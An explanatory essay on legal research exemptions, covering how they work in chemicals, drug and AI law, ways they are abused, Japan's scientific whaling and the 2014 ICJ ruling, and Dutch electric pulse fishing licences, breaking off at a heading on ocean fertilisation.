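# Research exemptions: how they are abused and how to design ones that resist gaming

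## What a research exemption is and how it gets abused

A research exemption lifts or relaxes a rule for activities classed as research, testing or development. Laws on chemicals, medicines, patents, wildlife and personal data contain such exemptions, as does the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Kostov (2026), writing about that Act, says research exemptions put scientists in a privileged position by leaving research out of the law, wholly or in part, or by attaching easier conditions to it. Because this privilege depends on how an activity is classified, people who are not doing research, or not only research, have reason to want the same classification.

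### Why lawmakers grant them

Many exemptions exist because the underlying rule was written with products in mind. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), anyone who intends to make or import a new chemical for commercial purposes must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days beforehand. That requirement suits a factory about to start production better than a chemist who makes a few grams of fifty compounds and throws forty-nine away. Research is usually smaller than the activity the rule targets, and often easier to contain. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests that containment may be why European chemicals law regulates scientific research less strictly than product development, since an accident under controlled conditions plausibly does less harm. This argument has limits, because a laboratory can work with a very small amount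 of a very dangerous virus.

Research also benefits people who did not pay for it, so a rule that stops a study harms others besides the researcher. Recital 25 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes a similar case, stating that the regulation should support innovation, respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development.

And sometimes a rule would defeat its own purpose without an exemption. US federal law requires a drug to have marketing approval before anyone ships it across state lines, but a company needs clinical evidence to win approval, and it will probably have to ship the drug to doctors in many states to gather that evidence. The regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), needs the research as much as the company does. The company therefore submits an "investigational new drug" application, which the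 FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application* explains is technically a request for an exemption from the approval rule.

### The parts of an exemption

Any research exemption has to specify which activity it covers, who decides whether a project qualifies (the classifier), what conditions apply, who checks that they are met, and when ordinary law applies again (the exit rule). The conditions mostly concern quantity, place, money and time.

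The EU and the US exempt research from their chemicals laws in different ways. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Its Article 9 (*Exemption from the general obligation to register*, 2016) suspends that duty for "product and process orientated" research. The EPA summarises the American counterpart in *Research and Development Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*.

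| Component | REACH, Article 9 | TSCA research exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Developing a product or process, or a new application of a substance | Experiments and analysis, including work to develop a product |
| Classifier | The company, which must notify the EU chemicals agency | The company, with no application |
| Quantity | As much as the research needs, with an estimate filed in advance | As much as the research needs |
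| Place and people | The company and its listed customers | A technically qualified supervisor; no distribution to consumers |
| Money | No condition on payment | Payment allowed |
| Time | Five years, with a possible extension | No fixed limit |
| Checks | The agency reviews the notification for completeness, and may ask for more information and impose conditions | The company keeps records and bears the burden of proof |
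| Exit | Register the substance, or collect what remains for disposal | Notify the EPA before commercial distribution outside research |

Both laws let the party that benefits from the exemption classify its own work as research. The European agency does not approve the claim, and the company may start two weeks after notifying it unless the agency objects. But the notification identifies the company and the substance, estimates the quantity, and lists every customer by name and address, so an official who grows suspicious three years later can check it against the facts. An American official would first have to discover that somebody was using the exemption. After that, the official has an advantage, because the company has to prove that it qualifies.

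The EPA considered a numerical limit on quantity but rejected it, concluding in the Federal Register (1986) that no single limit could accommodate the variety of research in the chemical industry. Everyone who commented on the point agreed. REACH does set a limit in a separate exemption for small-scale scientific research, which covers volumes below one tonne a year for each company, according to *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) from the EU chemicals agency, ECHA. An inspector can check a tonnage without asking what anyone intended, but the cutoff is arbitrary for volumes close to it. Rules on charging vary just as much. The TSCA exemption lets a company charge for research chemicals, whereas the US rule on experimental medical devices, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition of promotion and other practices*, caps the price at what recovers the costs of manufacture, research, development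 and handling.

Exit rules govern what happens to material left over when research ends. The EPA's 1986 rule forbids a company from selling leftover stocks of an experimental substance for uses other than research until the agency has reviewed a notice. The rule allows the sale of finished articles that came out of legitimate research. For example, a manufacturer may sell a car painted with an experimental pigment, but it may not sell the leftover paint for other uses without that review.

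### Four kinds of abuse

Mislabelling means calling an activity research when its real purpose is something else. For example, a clinic might sell an unapproved injection to anyone who can pay and enrol each buyer in a "study" whose data nobody analyses. The study is a pretext from the start, and the best evidence of this is the clinic's own conduct in setting the price, choosing patients and leaving the data unexamined.

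Drift is the gradual change of real research into commerce or routine operation while the exemption still applies. For example, a company might open a plant to test a new solvent and still call the work testing in its sixth year, when the plant has forty regular customers. This can happen even if the company was honest at the start. In US drug law, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) forbids a sponsor to distribute an investigational drug commercially, or to prolong an investigation "unduly" once the results appear sufficient to support a marketing application. The rule's weakness is that "unduly" is open to dispute. An expiry date is cruder but leaves less to argue about, although REACH allows the agency to extend its five-year exemption if the company can show that the research programme justifies it.

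A third abuse is to read a definition so narrowly that risky work falls outside it. Suppose a law requires special review for experiments that a scientist expects to make a virus more contagious, and the scientist writes on the form that they don't expect this. Checking whether the experiment is really research would find nothing wrong, because it may be genuine science and the abuse lies in how the scientist classified its risk.

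In a transfer, an exempt body does the work and a non-exempt one uses the result. For example, a university might train a face-recognition model on photographs licensed only for research, and the company that funded the project might then sell the model to shops. Each can describe its own part truthfully. The TSCA rules partly address this by requiring a manufacturer that passes on a research chemical to tell the recipient in writing to use it solely for research. Such a notice works only to the extent that someone tracks the material after the transfer, which is harder with data and software because they are much easier to copy than chemicals.

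### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Only some of this is illegal. Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply. A company that keeps an experimental AI system in the laboratory because the rules for marketed systems are expensive is avoiding those rules, and legislators presumably expected it to. Evasion means breaking the rule. The same company would be evading the rules if it sold the system to hospitals and told the regulator that only its scientists used it. A firm tempted to do this weighs the money it would save against the penalty and the chance of being caught.

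Legal scholars use the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) applied the term to the AI Act, searching the law for weak points as a security tester searches software. They counted a strategy as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to the law's intent, and is economically rational. The last criterion is easy to meet. By the estimates they collected, bringing some AI systems into compliance can cost as much as €400,000, while fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. A firm therefore has a financial reason to escape the Act's obligations while staying within its text.

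Article 2(6) of the Act exempts AI systems and models built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Yew and colleagues describe several ways to exploit it. A firm could claim the exemption and publish nothing, or publish work that only a company with its hardware could use. It could reclassify projects aimed at the market as research to keep talented people and patents away from competitors, then commercialise them once the market is empty and compliance is affordable. Or it could move work into its research division knowing that some of the data and models would probably end up in products, and deliberately avoid checking.

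These are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little such behaviour has been documented under such a new law, and that courts may make some of the strategies implausible. Their historical precedents for abusing exemptions also fit their first criterion poorly. They cite Japan's scientific whaling permits, which an international court ruled in 2014 fell outside the treaty's research exception, and defendants in US patent cases who claimed an "experimental use" exemption for money-making activities and lost. In both, conduct that could be presented as compliant turned out not to be, so much avoision may be evasion that no court has ruled on yet.

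Scholars disagree about how much the AI Act's research exemption covers. Yew and colleagues, following earlier scholarship, think it does not clearly exclude commercial research. Pistillo reads it more strictly, arguing that the words "specifically" and "sole", together with Recital 25's separate treatment of "product-oriented" research, confine the exemption to models with no purpose except science. If a company uses an unreleased model in-house to improve its next product and calls this research, that is avoision on the looser reading but may be a plain breach on Pistillo's. The uncertainty affects honest researchers too, and *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that they may lose the exemption by publishing a model alongside a paper.

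### Why abuse is hard to prove

A "sole purpose" test is hard to apply when a project has several purposes or its purpose changes. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, point out that goals change during a project and that original intent is difficult to prove afterwards. Some public funders require a commercial partner before they will fund a study. Even investigators acting in good faith may be unable to say whether their work is curiosity-driven research or the early stage of a product.

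The best measurements of the problem come from drug trials, where manufacturers have sometimes used the research label to get doctors' attention rather than to avoid a rule. A "seeding trial" is one that a manufacturer runs mainly to get doctors used to prescribing its drug. Barbour, Burch and colleagues (2016), in *Characterisation of trials where marketing purposes have been influential in study design*, examined 194 drug trials that six leading medical journals published in 2011. Six reviewers rated each trial for signs of a marketing purpose and agreed that 41 (21 per cent) were suspect. These trials recruited from a median of 171 centres, compared with 13 for the trials the reviewers cleared. That difference is partly circular, because the reviewers had already agreed to treat many small sites as a warning sign.

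Barbour and colleagues found that the suspected trials were often better reported than the rest: 83 per cent gave safety outcomes and adverse events in the abstract, compared with 54 per cent of the unsuspected ones. They then ran a cluster analysis, which groups items by overall similarity, to see whether the trials' features would separate the two kinds without anyone's judgement. The analysis did not separate them, because one of its two clusters contained 36 of the 41 suspected trials but also 33 unsuspected ones. The journals' editors denied that marketing had played a key part in any of the trials they had published. Because there is no independent way to check the classifications, the 21 per cent figure is only an informed opinion about prevalence.

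Proof that a trial was run for marketing tends to come from the company's own documents. Merck's trial of the painkiller Vioxx is a known case because litigation brought out internal papers in which, according to *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research*, marketing executives described a trial "designed and executed in the spirit of the Merck marketing principles". *Clinical drug trials in general practice* reports that seeding trials have usually come to light through court documents. Even such an admission does not show that the data were worthless. *Marketing trials, marketing tricks* treats commercial influence as a spectrum, on which a single trial can both produce usable evidence and promote the drug. An inspector looking for fake science may therefore find a well-run study that was done for marketing.

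### When the research label brings more oversight

In research on human subjects the incentive is reversed, and people have a reason to avoid calling their work research. US rules define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and a project that meets the definition generally needs review by an ethics board, known as an institutional review board or IRB. A hospital that changes a procedure to improve its own care is doing "quality improvement", which needs no such review, and a company trying out two versions of a service on its customers can call that product testing. Advarra's *Quality Improvement Project vs Human Subject Research*, from a commercial review board, advises staff who want to publish a quality improvement project to tell the journal that it is not research and to keep the word out of their description. This is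 accurate labelling if the project really is quality improvement, but the same advice would help someone pass off research as quality improvement. In *Many quality improvement studies are research needing IRB review*, the co-chair of one university's board urges quality staff to submit their proposals anyway, even though most would turn out to be exempt or get a quick review. The Medical University of South Carolina's *Quality Improvement vs Research* has staff look at what the project does, including whether several sites are taking part under a common protocol and whether the primary intent is to produce generalizable knowledge, for instance by testing a hypothesis or assigning subjects at random. Publishing the results does not by itself turn a project into research.

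## Purpose tests: Japan's scientific whaling and the 2014 court ruling

A purpose test can examine what people say they intend or what they do. The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, had to choose between the two in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia had challenged Japan's programme of killing whales in the Southern Ocean under research permits. The judges compared the programme's sample sizes, catches and publications with its stated aims, and ruled against Japan. Japan later returned to the Antarctic with a new research programme, and in 2019 it left the whaling treaty.

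### What Article VIII allows

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling created a commission of member governments, which sets catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Article VIII exempts research from those limits. Any member government may permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever restrictions on number and other conditions it "thinks fit". Permit holders must process the whales "so far as practicable", and the government decides what happens to the proceeds, so selling the meat is lawful.

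Under Article VIII, a government decides whether whaling counts as scientific, and that government may itself want the whaling to continue. The article sets no limit on the number of whales and has no expiry date. Outside scrutiny comes from the commission's Scientific Committee, whose members are mostly scientists nominated by governments. Since 1979 governments have had to show the committee their proposed permits in advance, but the committee can only comment on them, and when its members disagree it generally avoids adopting the majority's view.

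The research exemption mattered little while commercial whaling was legal, because anyone who wanted whale meat could hunt for it openly. In a separate opinion summarised by the International Court of Justice, Judge Xue observed that killing whales for research was not an issue in those years. In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban under the treaty, but withdrew the objection in 1986. Australia told the Court that the United States had threatened trade sanctions. The ban took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan's Antarctic research programme, JARPA, began the following season.

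Australia thought the timing showed that Japan's aim was to keep whaling. It quoted a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such remarks out of context. It said it had reason to start collecting data as soon as possible, because supporters of the moratorium had justified it by the lack of good data on whale stocks. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can want both to keep its whaling fleet at work and to collect the data.

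JARPA killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. Its yearly target was 300 at first and later 400, give or take 10 per cent. JARPA II replaced it in November 2005, with a yearly target of 850 minke whales, give or take 10 per cent, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Japan issued the permits for both programmes to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government subsidised and supervised. A separate programme in the North Pacific took 211 whales of four species in 2012, according to *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling* (2015). South Korea, Iceland and Norway also issued research permits after the moratorium, for far fewer animals.

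### The Court's two questions

Before examining the programme, the International Court of Justice had to decide how closely it could review Japan's decision to issue permits. Japan first argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to judge it, and that the Court should intervene only if the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that the decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court held that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions, but that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". It also looked to Japan to explain the basis for its decision, and much of the case came to depend on that explanation.

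The Court then asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research. Australia had proposed a definition drawn up by its expert witness, the mathematical biologist Marc Mangel. *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (Mangel, 2016) lists its four requirements: a conceptual framework that yields testable predictions, statistically sound sample sizes, regular peer review, and a design that avoids harming the whale stocks. By these criteria, Mangel judged that JARPA II collected data but was not a programme for purposes of scientific research.

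The judges declined to adopt this definition or to write another. The treaty has none, and they thought Mangel's criteria described well-conceived research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words. Work can be research without peer review, for instance, even though peer review is common among scientists. Australia also relied on commission resolutions that discouraged killing whales where other methods would do, but these were recommendations, and some had passed without Japan's support. The Court therefore applied a lenient test. It found that JARPA II counted broadly as scientific research because its scientific staff systematically collected and analysed data on subjects that the commission's guidelines recognised.

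The harder question was whether Japan was killing the whales "for purposes of" that research. The Court treated this as a separate requirement, since a programme could be scientific and still kill whales for some other reason. The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They said they would consider the decision to use lethal methods, the scale of the killing, how the scientists chose sample sizes, the gap between target and actual catches, the time frame, the scientific output, and cooperation with related research.

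The Court refused to search for hidden motives. It reasoned that governments often pursue several goals with one policy, so an official's wish to preserve the whaling industry would not disqualify an otherwise sound programme. But the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

The Court applied the same reasoning to sales of whale meat. Article VIII permits these sales, and Japan used the proceeds to fund the research, as some fishing fleets have done with research catches. The Court held that this did not by itself disqualify a permit from the exemption, but that a government may not raise funds for research by killing more whales than the research reasonably needs. This test is more workable than a ban on revenue or an inquiry into profit motives, because a reviewer need only decide whether the research would require as many whales if the meat were worthless.

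There was some evidence that the need for funding and the demand for meat influenced JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme. Lars Walløe, Japan's expert witness, had the impression that funding considerations had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that. A paper Japan submitted to the Scientific Committee in 2007 described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of research. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court made only limited use of this remark, in considering Japan's argument that commercial whalers take valuable species while researchers also take worthless ones. The judges noted that nearly all the whales killed under JARPA II belonged to a species prized for its flavour.

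### How Japan arrived at 850

Japan's scientists first listed what they wanted to track, such as pregnancy rates, age at sexual maturity and blubber thickness. They decided how to measure each item, such as using a whale's ear plugs to estimate its age. For each item, they calculated how many whales they would need to detect a change of a given size within a given period, and chose a sample size from the results. They then chose one total that would serve most of the items. Australia accepted the formula but disputed Japan's choice of inputs.

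One of Japan's own tables, reproduced in the judgment, shows how much those choices mattered. The figures here give the number of minke whales needed each year to detect a decline from 90 per cent in the proportion of mature females that are pregnant.

| Yearly decline to detect | Six-year study | Twelve-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 2.5% | 210 | 27 |
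| 3% | 138 | 18 |

Doubling the length of the study cuts the yearly catch to about an eighth, because a steady decline adds up and each extra season provides more observations. At a decline of 1.5 per cent, the six-year study would kill 3,978 whales in total and the twelve-year study 1,044. Japan's scientists chose the six-year period and recommended between 663 and 1,617 whales a year for this item. For most items, they calculated between 800 and 1,000.

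Japan said that it wanted to detect changes as promptly as possible, and the Court did not find six years unreasonable in itself. But the research plan did not explain the choice, and Japan's lawyers changed their explanation. They said at one stage that the period matched the programme's own six-yearly review, then withdrew this and said that it matched the review period for the commission's method of setting catch limits. Walløe gave the same reason but also called the choice arbitrary. The plan also gave little reason for the rates of change it aimed to detect, except for age at sexual maturity.

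Australia argued that Japan had started with a total of about 850 whales and picked inputs that produced it. The Court did not fully adopt this theory. It said that poor explanations do not prove that a decision lacks a scientific basis, but that the missing reasons lent support to Australia's account.

Japan had more trouble defending its targets for fin and humpback whales. It had justified doubling the minke target by citing new objectives, chiefly a model of how whale species compete for krill, the small crustaceans they eat. Such a model needs data on several species. Yet for fin and humpback whales, the scientists had used a twelve-year period, although the programme was due for review after six, and had set the sample at 50 of each. By their own calculations, they needed at least 131 of each species every year to detect the change they had specified in age at sexual maturity. Walløe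 called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". Most of the fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could haul aboard only the smaller ones, so the sample could not be random.

Japan's sample was therefore too small for the species that were supposed to justify the larger minke catch. The judges could see this from Japan's own documents and witness, without deciding whether the krill theory was right.

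The judges also doubted that the two programmes differed enough to explain the increase. JARPA and JARPA II covered many of the same subjects using the same methods. Japan launched the second programme a year before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing the first, saying a pause would have left a gap of a year or two in the data. The Court asked why, if continuity was the aim, Japan had not kept to JARPA's maximum of 440 minke whales during the two-year trial phase. Japan took 853 in the first season alone.

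### What the fleet caught and what the scientists published

After that first season, the catches never again reached the target.

| Species | Yearly target | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, give or take 10% | 853 in 2005–06, 505 in 2006–07, 551 in 2007–08, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50, after a trial phase with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after a trial phase with a target of zero | None |

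Japan blamed the shortfall on a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the whaling commission's chair. Australia suspected that demand for whale meat had fallen. The Court thought no single cause explained the shortfall, and noted that the catches of 505 and 551 came before the sabotage Japan had described.

The shortfall counted against Japan because of how it responded. Japan kept the same objectives and targets every year. It told the Court that smaller catches could still give useful results if it ran the research for longer or accepted less precision, which implied that the programme had never needed 850 whales. Japan also said it could study fin and humpback whales for its ecosystem model without killing them, which made it unclear why it had to kill minke whales for the same model.

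A judge asked what analysis Japan had made, before setting its targets, of non-lethal methods such as taking small skin samples, attaching satellite tags and counting whales from ships. Both sides agreed that these methods cannot be used to examine a whale's stomach contents, and the Court accepted that some killing could be reasonable. But in reply Japan produced only two documents, a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement within the Scientific Committee and a 2007 paper on the earlier programme. The research plan gave the matter two short paragraphs. The judges found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether it could kill fewer whales and use other methods more.

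JARPA II had no end date, though it had a review every six years. Japan explained that monitoring an ecosystem is a continuing task, which is true of much environmental research. The Court said that a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate, and it listed the open-ended schedule among the features that cast doubt on whether the programme was for purposes of research. An open-ended schedule is weak evidence of pretence on its own, but here it made the other problems worse because Japan could answer every shortfall by promising to carry on for longer.

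By the time of the judgment, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II and could cite two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. One used data from seven whales and the other from two, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. Japan had also given three presentations at scientific meetings and sent eight papers to the Scientific Committee, six of which were voyage reports. The judges accepted that the main results would come later, but the first six-year phase had already finished, and they called the output limited.

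The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits were not for purposes of scientific research. It did not rule that JARPA II was commercial whaling. It held that all whaling outside Article VIII, except aboriginal subsistence whaling, is subject to the ordinary rules, including the moratorium. Once the research justification failed, those rules applied without any finding of dishonesty, and Australia did not have to prove Japan's real purpose. This partly solves the problem of proving mislabelling, since evidence of a pretext is usually in private documents.

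### The dissenting judges

Four judges dissented. According to the International Court of Justice's summary, Judge Owada argued that the treaty leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit. He said the Court should have presumed that government's good faith and required Australia to show that the programme was unreasonable. Judge Abraham thought the majority had only accumulated doubts, which were not enough. Both objected that the Court had taken on the work of a scientific committee.

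Judge Yusuf pointed out that the Scientific Committee had found uses for JARPA II's data and had never recommended against its permits, though it had recommended against some other proposals. According to *ICJ Halts Antarctic Whaling*, he also found the majority's reasoning paradoxical, because it accepted that JARPA II was broadly scientific research but denied that it was for purposes of scientific research. This is less paradoxical than Yusuf suggested. If a study needs 200 animals and researchers kill 850, the study may be genuine, but it does not explain the other 650. Judge Bennouna objected that the Court had found breaches of rules on commercial whaling without showing that the whaling was commercial. He thought it was not, since Japan did not run the programme for profit.

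Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, answered the charge that the judges were doing science. In his view, Japan had to prove only that its programme was justifiable, meaning supported by coherent scientific reasoning, rather than justified. The Court had to check whether such reasoning existed for the central decisions, not whether the programme was valuable or the best available. He found almost none for the lethal methods, the sample sizes or the response to low catches.

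The record supports Keith on most points. When experts disagreed about whether ear plugs give reliable ages or whether stomach contents could still provide new information, the Court did not decide the matter. Its main findings concern inconsistent arithmetic, studies that Japan had not done, and targets that it had not revised. Owada's objection about the burden of proof is harder to dismiss. The gaps in Japan's explanation counted so heavily because the Court expected Japan to fill them. If Australia had carried the whole burden, the same gaps might have saved the programme. For anyone drafting an exemption, who has to produce the evidence may matter more than how the purpose test is worded. The American chemicals rule already described puts that burden on the company.

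### Is the test circular?

In *The ICJ Whaling Case*, Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) criticise the judgment for letting a state define its own obligations. As they read it, a government chooses its own objectives, the Court barely examines whether these are scientific, and the programme passes if its methods fit them. They imagine a government that sets out to study how eating whale meat affects public health. Killing whales would be part of the method, so the hunt would appear lawful.

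The example is deliberately absurd, and it exaggerates a little, because a court applying the test could still ask how many people the study needed, how much meat they would eat, and whether meat already in cold storage would do. But the court could not reject the question itself as silly. The test catches a programme that is too big for its aims, so a government that wants to kill a lot of whales can choose a research question that takes a lot of whales to answer.

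Gogarty and Lawrence also argue that the test works only in retrospect. Judges would need several years of data on catches and results before they could call a programme unreasonable, and by then the whales would be dead. This is true of the evidence about catches and publications, but much of the other evidence against JARPA II was available in 2005. A reviewer with the research plan could have seen that the scientists wanted 50 whales when their own calculations required 131, that they had used different periods for different species, and that they had barely considered other methods. That year, 63 participants in the Scientific Committee refused to review the plan because the review of the first programme was unfinished, and they submitted separate comments criticising the plan's objectives and methods. The committee had no power to act on such criticism, and the court did not rule against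 the programme until 2014.

They propose that the Court give "scientific research" its ordinary meaning in the context of a whaling treaty, with help from independent experts whom the Court appoints. That would exclude the public health study, because the research would have to seek knowledge about whales. It might have done little to stop JARPA II, which studied whales systematically and would satisfy most dictionary definitions of research. Independent experts could have made more difference, particularly if they had seen the plan before the fleet sailed.

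Mangel was more satisfied, although the Court had rejected his definition. He thought the judges had engaged with the scientific evidence while making a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. He suggested that this objective process could have a lasting influence on international environmental law.

### After the judgment

The Court ordered Japan to revoke its JARPA II permits and to issue no more under that programme. Japan complied immediately and, according to Mangel, did not hunt whales in the Southern Ocean in the 2014–15 season. Its North Pacific research hunt, which was not part of the case, went ahead in 2014.

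Australia had also asked for an order against any future permits that were not for scientific research. The Court thought this unnecessary because the treaty already barred every member from issuing such permits. It said that it expected Japan to take account of its reasoning, but did not specify how many whales would have been reasonable.

Japan's next Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, began in the 2015–16 season. It had a fixed length of twelve years and a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 4,000 in all, with no fin whales or humpbacks. These terms nominally met several of the Court's criticisms. The target was well under half of JARPA II's, but more than three times the fleet's catch in 2012–13. Two scientists writing in *Nature*, whom Gogarty and Lawrence describe as members of the Scientific Committee, said that Japan had "failed to alter its plans in any meaningful way". Japan maintained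 that it had given due regard to the committee's recommendations.

The whaling commission tried to strengthen its own review through Resolution 2014-5, adopted in September 2014 over Japan's opposition. It told its Scientific Committee to apply the Court's reasoning to new proposals, and asked governments to issue no permits until the committee had reported and the commission had considered the report. The commission met only every two years, so a government that complied could have waited a long time. But the resolution was a recommendation, and Article VIII still left the final decision to the government issuing the permit. Japan sent its fleet to the Antarctic before the commission met again.

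No court ever reviewed NEWREP-A. In October 2015, shortly before the first voyage, Japan stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about research on living resources of the sea, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. This was lawful, because states consent to the Court's jurisdiction and may limit that consent, as Australia had done in 2002 for maritime boundary disputes. But Japan, which had the largest research whaling programme, could no longer be sued there over it without agreeing to the case. A purpose test that relies on a court is of little use when the party being judged can opt out of the court's jurisdiction.

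Japan announced in December 2018 that it would leave the convention, and its departure took effect on 30 June 2019. It ended its research hunts in the Antarctic and the North Pacific and resumed commercial whaling the next day, in its own territorial waters and exclusive economic zone. The Court had not ordered any of this. Since the moratorium no longer bound Japan, it no longer needed an exemption and did not have to present its catch as research. The withdrawal left Antarctic minke whales better off than the judgment alone had, but whales near Japan were now hunted openly for commercial purposes. In 2024 the government added fin whales to the species that its fleet may take.

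*Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026), an opinion article in People's Daily Online, from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reports that this whaling was continuing in July 2026 and calls it illegal. A legal case against the present hunt can no longer rely on the moratorium and would have to use other rules, such as the duty under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to cooperate in conserving marine mammals.

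## Rules about money: electric pulse fishing and ocean fertilisation

Japan could lawfully sell the meat of whales it killed for research, and the International Court of Justice objected only to a catch larger than the research needed. A stricter rule would stop researchers from profiting from the exempt activity at all. European fisheries law let boats sell fish caught on trips classed as research, and electric pulse fishing, a banned method, spread to 84 Dutch vessels. Members of the treaties on dumping at sea were stricter about ocean fertilisation, which is adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Under guidelines they adopted in 2010, nobody should make money directly from such an experiment.

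### How 84 Dutch trawlers came to fish with electricity

A conventional beam trawl drags heavy chains across the seabed to drive sole and other flatfish into the net. Dragging the chains uses a lot of fuel, brings up unwanted fish and disturbs life on the seabed, according to *Pulse fisheries* by Wageningen University & Research, a Dutch university that studied pulse trawling. A pulse trawl replaces the chains with electrodes, whose current startles the fish off the bottom.

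The European Union banned fishing with electricity in 1998. From 2007 it let each member state fit up to 5 per cent of its beam trawlers with pulse gear. Dutch owners had good reason to want the lighter gear because their fleet was losing money and it saved fuel. The number of licences then grew under three legal headings, which the French campaign group Bloom set out in two statements, BLOOM (2017) and BLOOM (2019).

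| Dutch licences | Granted | Legal heading |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | From 2007 | The 5 per cent allowance |
| 20 | 2010 | Scientific research |
| 42 | 2014 | Five-year pilot project |

BLOOM calculated that even the original 22 were too many, because 5 per cent of the 372 Dutch beam trawlers in 2007 came to 18. The fleet had shrunk to 304 by 2017, which would have allowed 15. BLOOM also argued that a fishery already ten years old could not be a pilot project.

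The research licences were based on an article of the 1998 regulation that exempted fishing solely for scientific investigation. The article did not limit the number of boats, and crews could sell what they caught, so a research licence was worth about as much to a boat owner as a commercial one. DutchNews.nl reported in *Brussels recommends legal action against Netherlands over pulse fishing permits* (2019) that owners had invested millions of euros in the equipment. Owners who have borrowed to convert their boats will press hard to keep their licences.

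### The research was real

Scientists did study the method, and much of what they found favoured it. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments on fisheries, compared the two kinds of trawl, assuming each caught the whole North Sea sole quota. It concluded that pulse trawls had fewer environmental and ecological effects, according to NIOZ, the Dutch institute for sea research. Justin Tiano, a doctoral student at NIOZ, ran large field experiments aboard commercial vessels and controlled experiments in the laboratory. Dutch industry bodies quoted in FiskerForum's *Pulse ban upheld* said more than ten years of research had shown that pulse fishing greatly reduced by-catch, fuel use and seabed damage.

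The research gave good reasons to use some commercial boats, but nowhere near 84. A study of fuel consumption needs vessels that fish as they normally would, and selling the catch helps to pay for the days at sea. In 2015 advisers at ICES, the body whose comparison later favoured pulse gear, objected that science did not justify so many licences. The test from the whaling case gives the same answer, because it is hard to believe that researchers would have asked for a fleet of that size if the sole had been worthless.

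By its own account (BLOOM, 2021), Bloom complained to the European Commission in October 2017, got no answer, and went to the EU's ombudsman in November 2018. In February 2019 it released a letter showing that Commission officials recommended legal action against the Netherlands. Bloom said that 70 of the 84 permits were illegal.

In 2019, before the complaint was resolved, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, adopted new fisheries rules. These restored the full ban from 1 July 2021 and kept the 5 per cent allowance until then. The pilot licences expired in June 2019, after the Dutch minister had extended them for several months. By January 2020 the Netherlands had 22 licences left, still more than the legal maximum, which BLOOM (2020) put at 15.

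The Netherlands asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the ban, arguing that lawmakers had not relied on the best scientific opinions when they compared pulse gear with beam trawls, according to NL Times' *European court upholds ban on electric pulse fishing; Blow to Dutch sector* (2021). The court dismissed the case in April 2021. It found that the legislature has wide discretion in this field and need not base its choice only on scientific and technical opinions, as stated in its press release, *The Court of Justice dismisses the action brought by the Netherlands* (2021).

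A method with decent evidence behind it is now illegal, and many of the boats have gone back to dragging chains, which Bloom itself deplored. The licences made the Dutch position harder to defend, but they were not the only cause, because small-scale fishermen in neighbouring countries opposed electric fishing anyway. Wageningen's *EU pulse fishing ban does not limit future innovation* says a key lesson for the Netherlands is to work with neighbouring countries, after a "solo strategy" of temporary exemptions and bilateral deals with the Commission. The Dutch government has since announced that it wants the method allowed again, according to Curation's *Dutch government pushes to reauthorise banned electric pulse fishing*.

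The 2019 rules kept a research exemption and still let crews earn money, but they now allow somebody other than the licensing government to question the size of the fleet. If a project uses more than a handful of commercial boats, the Commission can ask the EU's scientific committee on fisheries whether the research justifies that number. If the committee says no, the member state has to change the terms of the research.

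### The dumping treaties and the money rule

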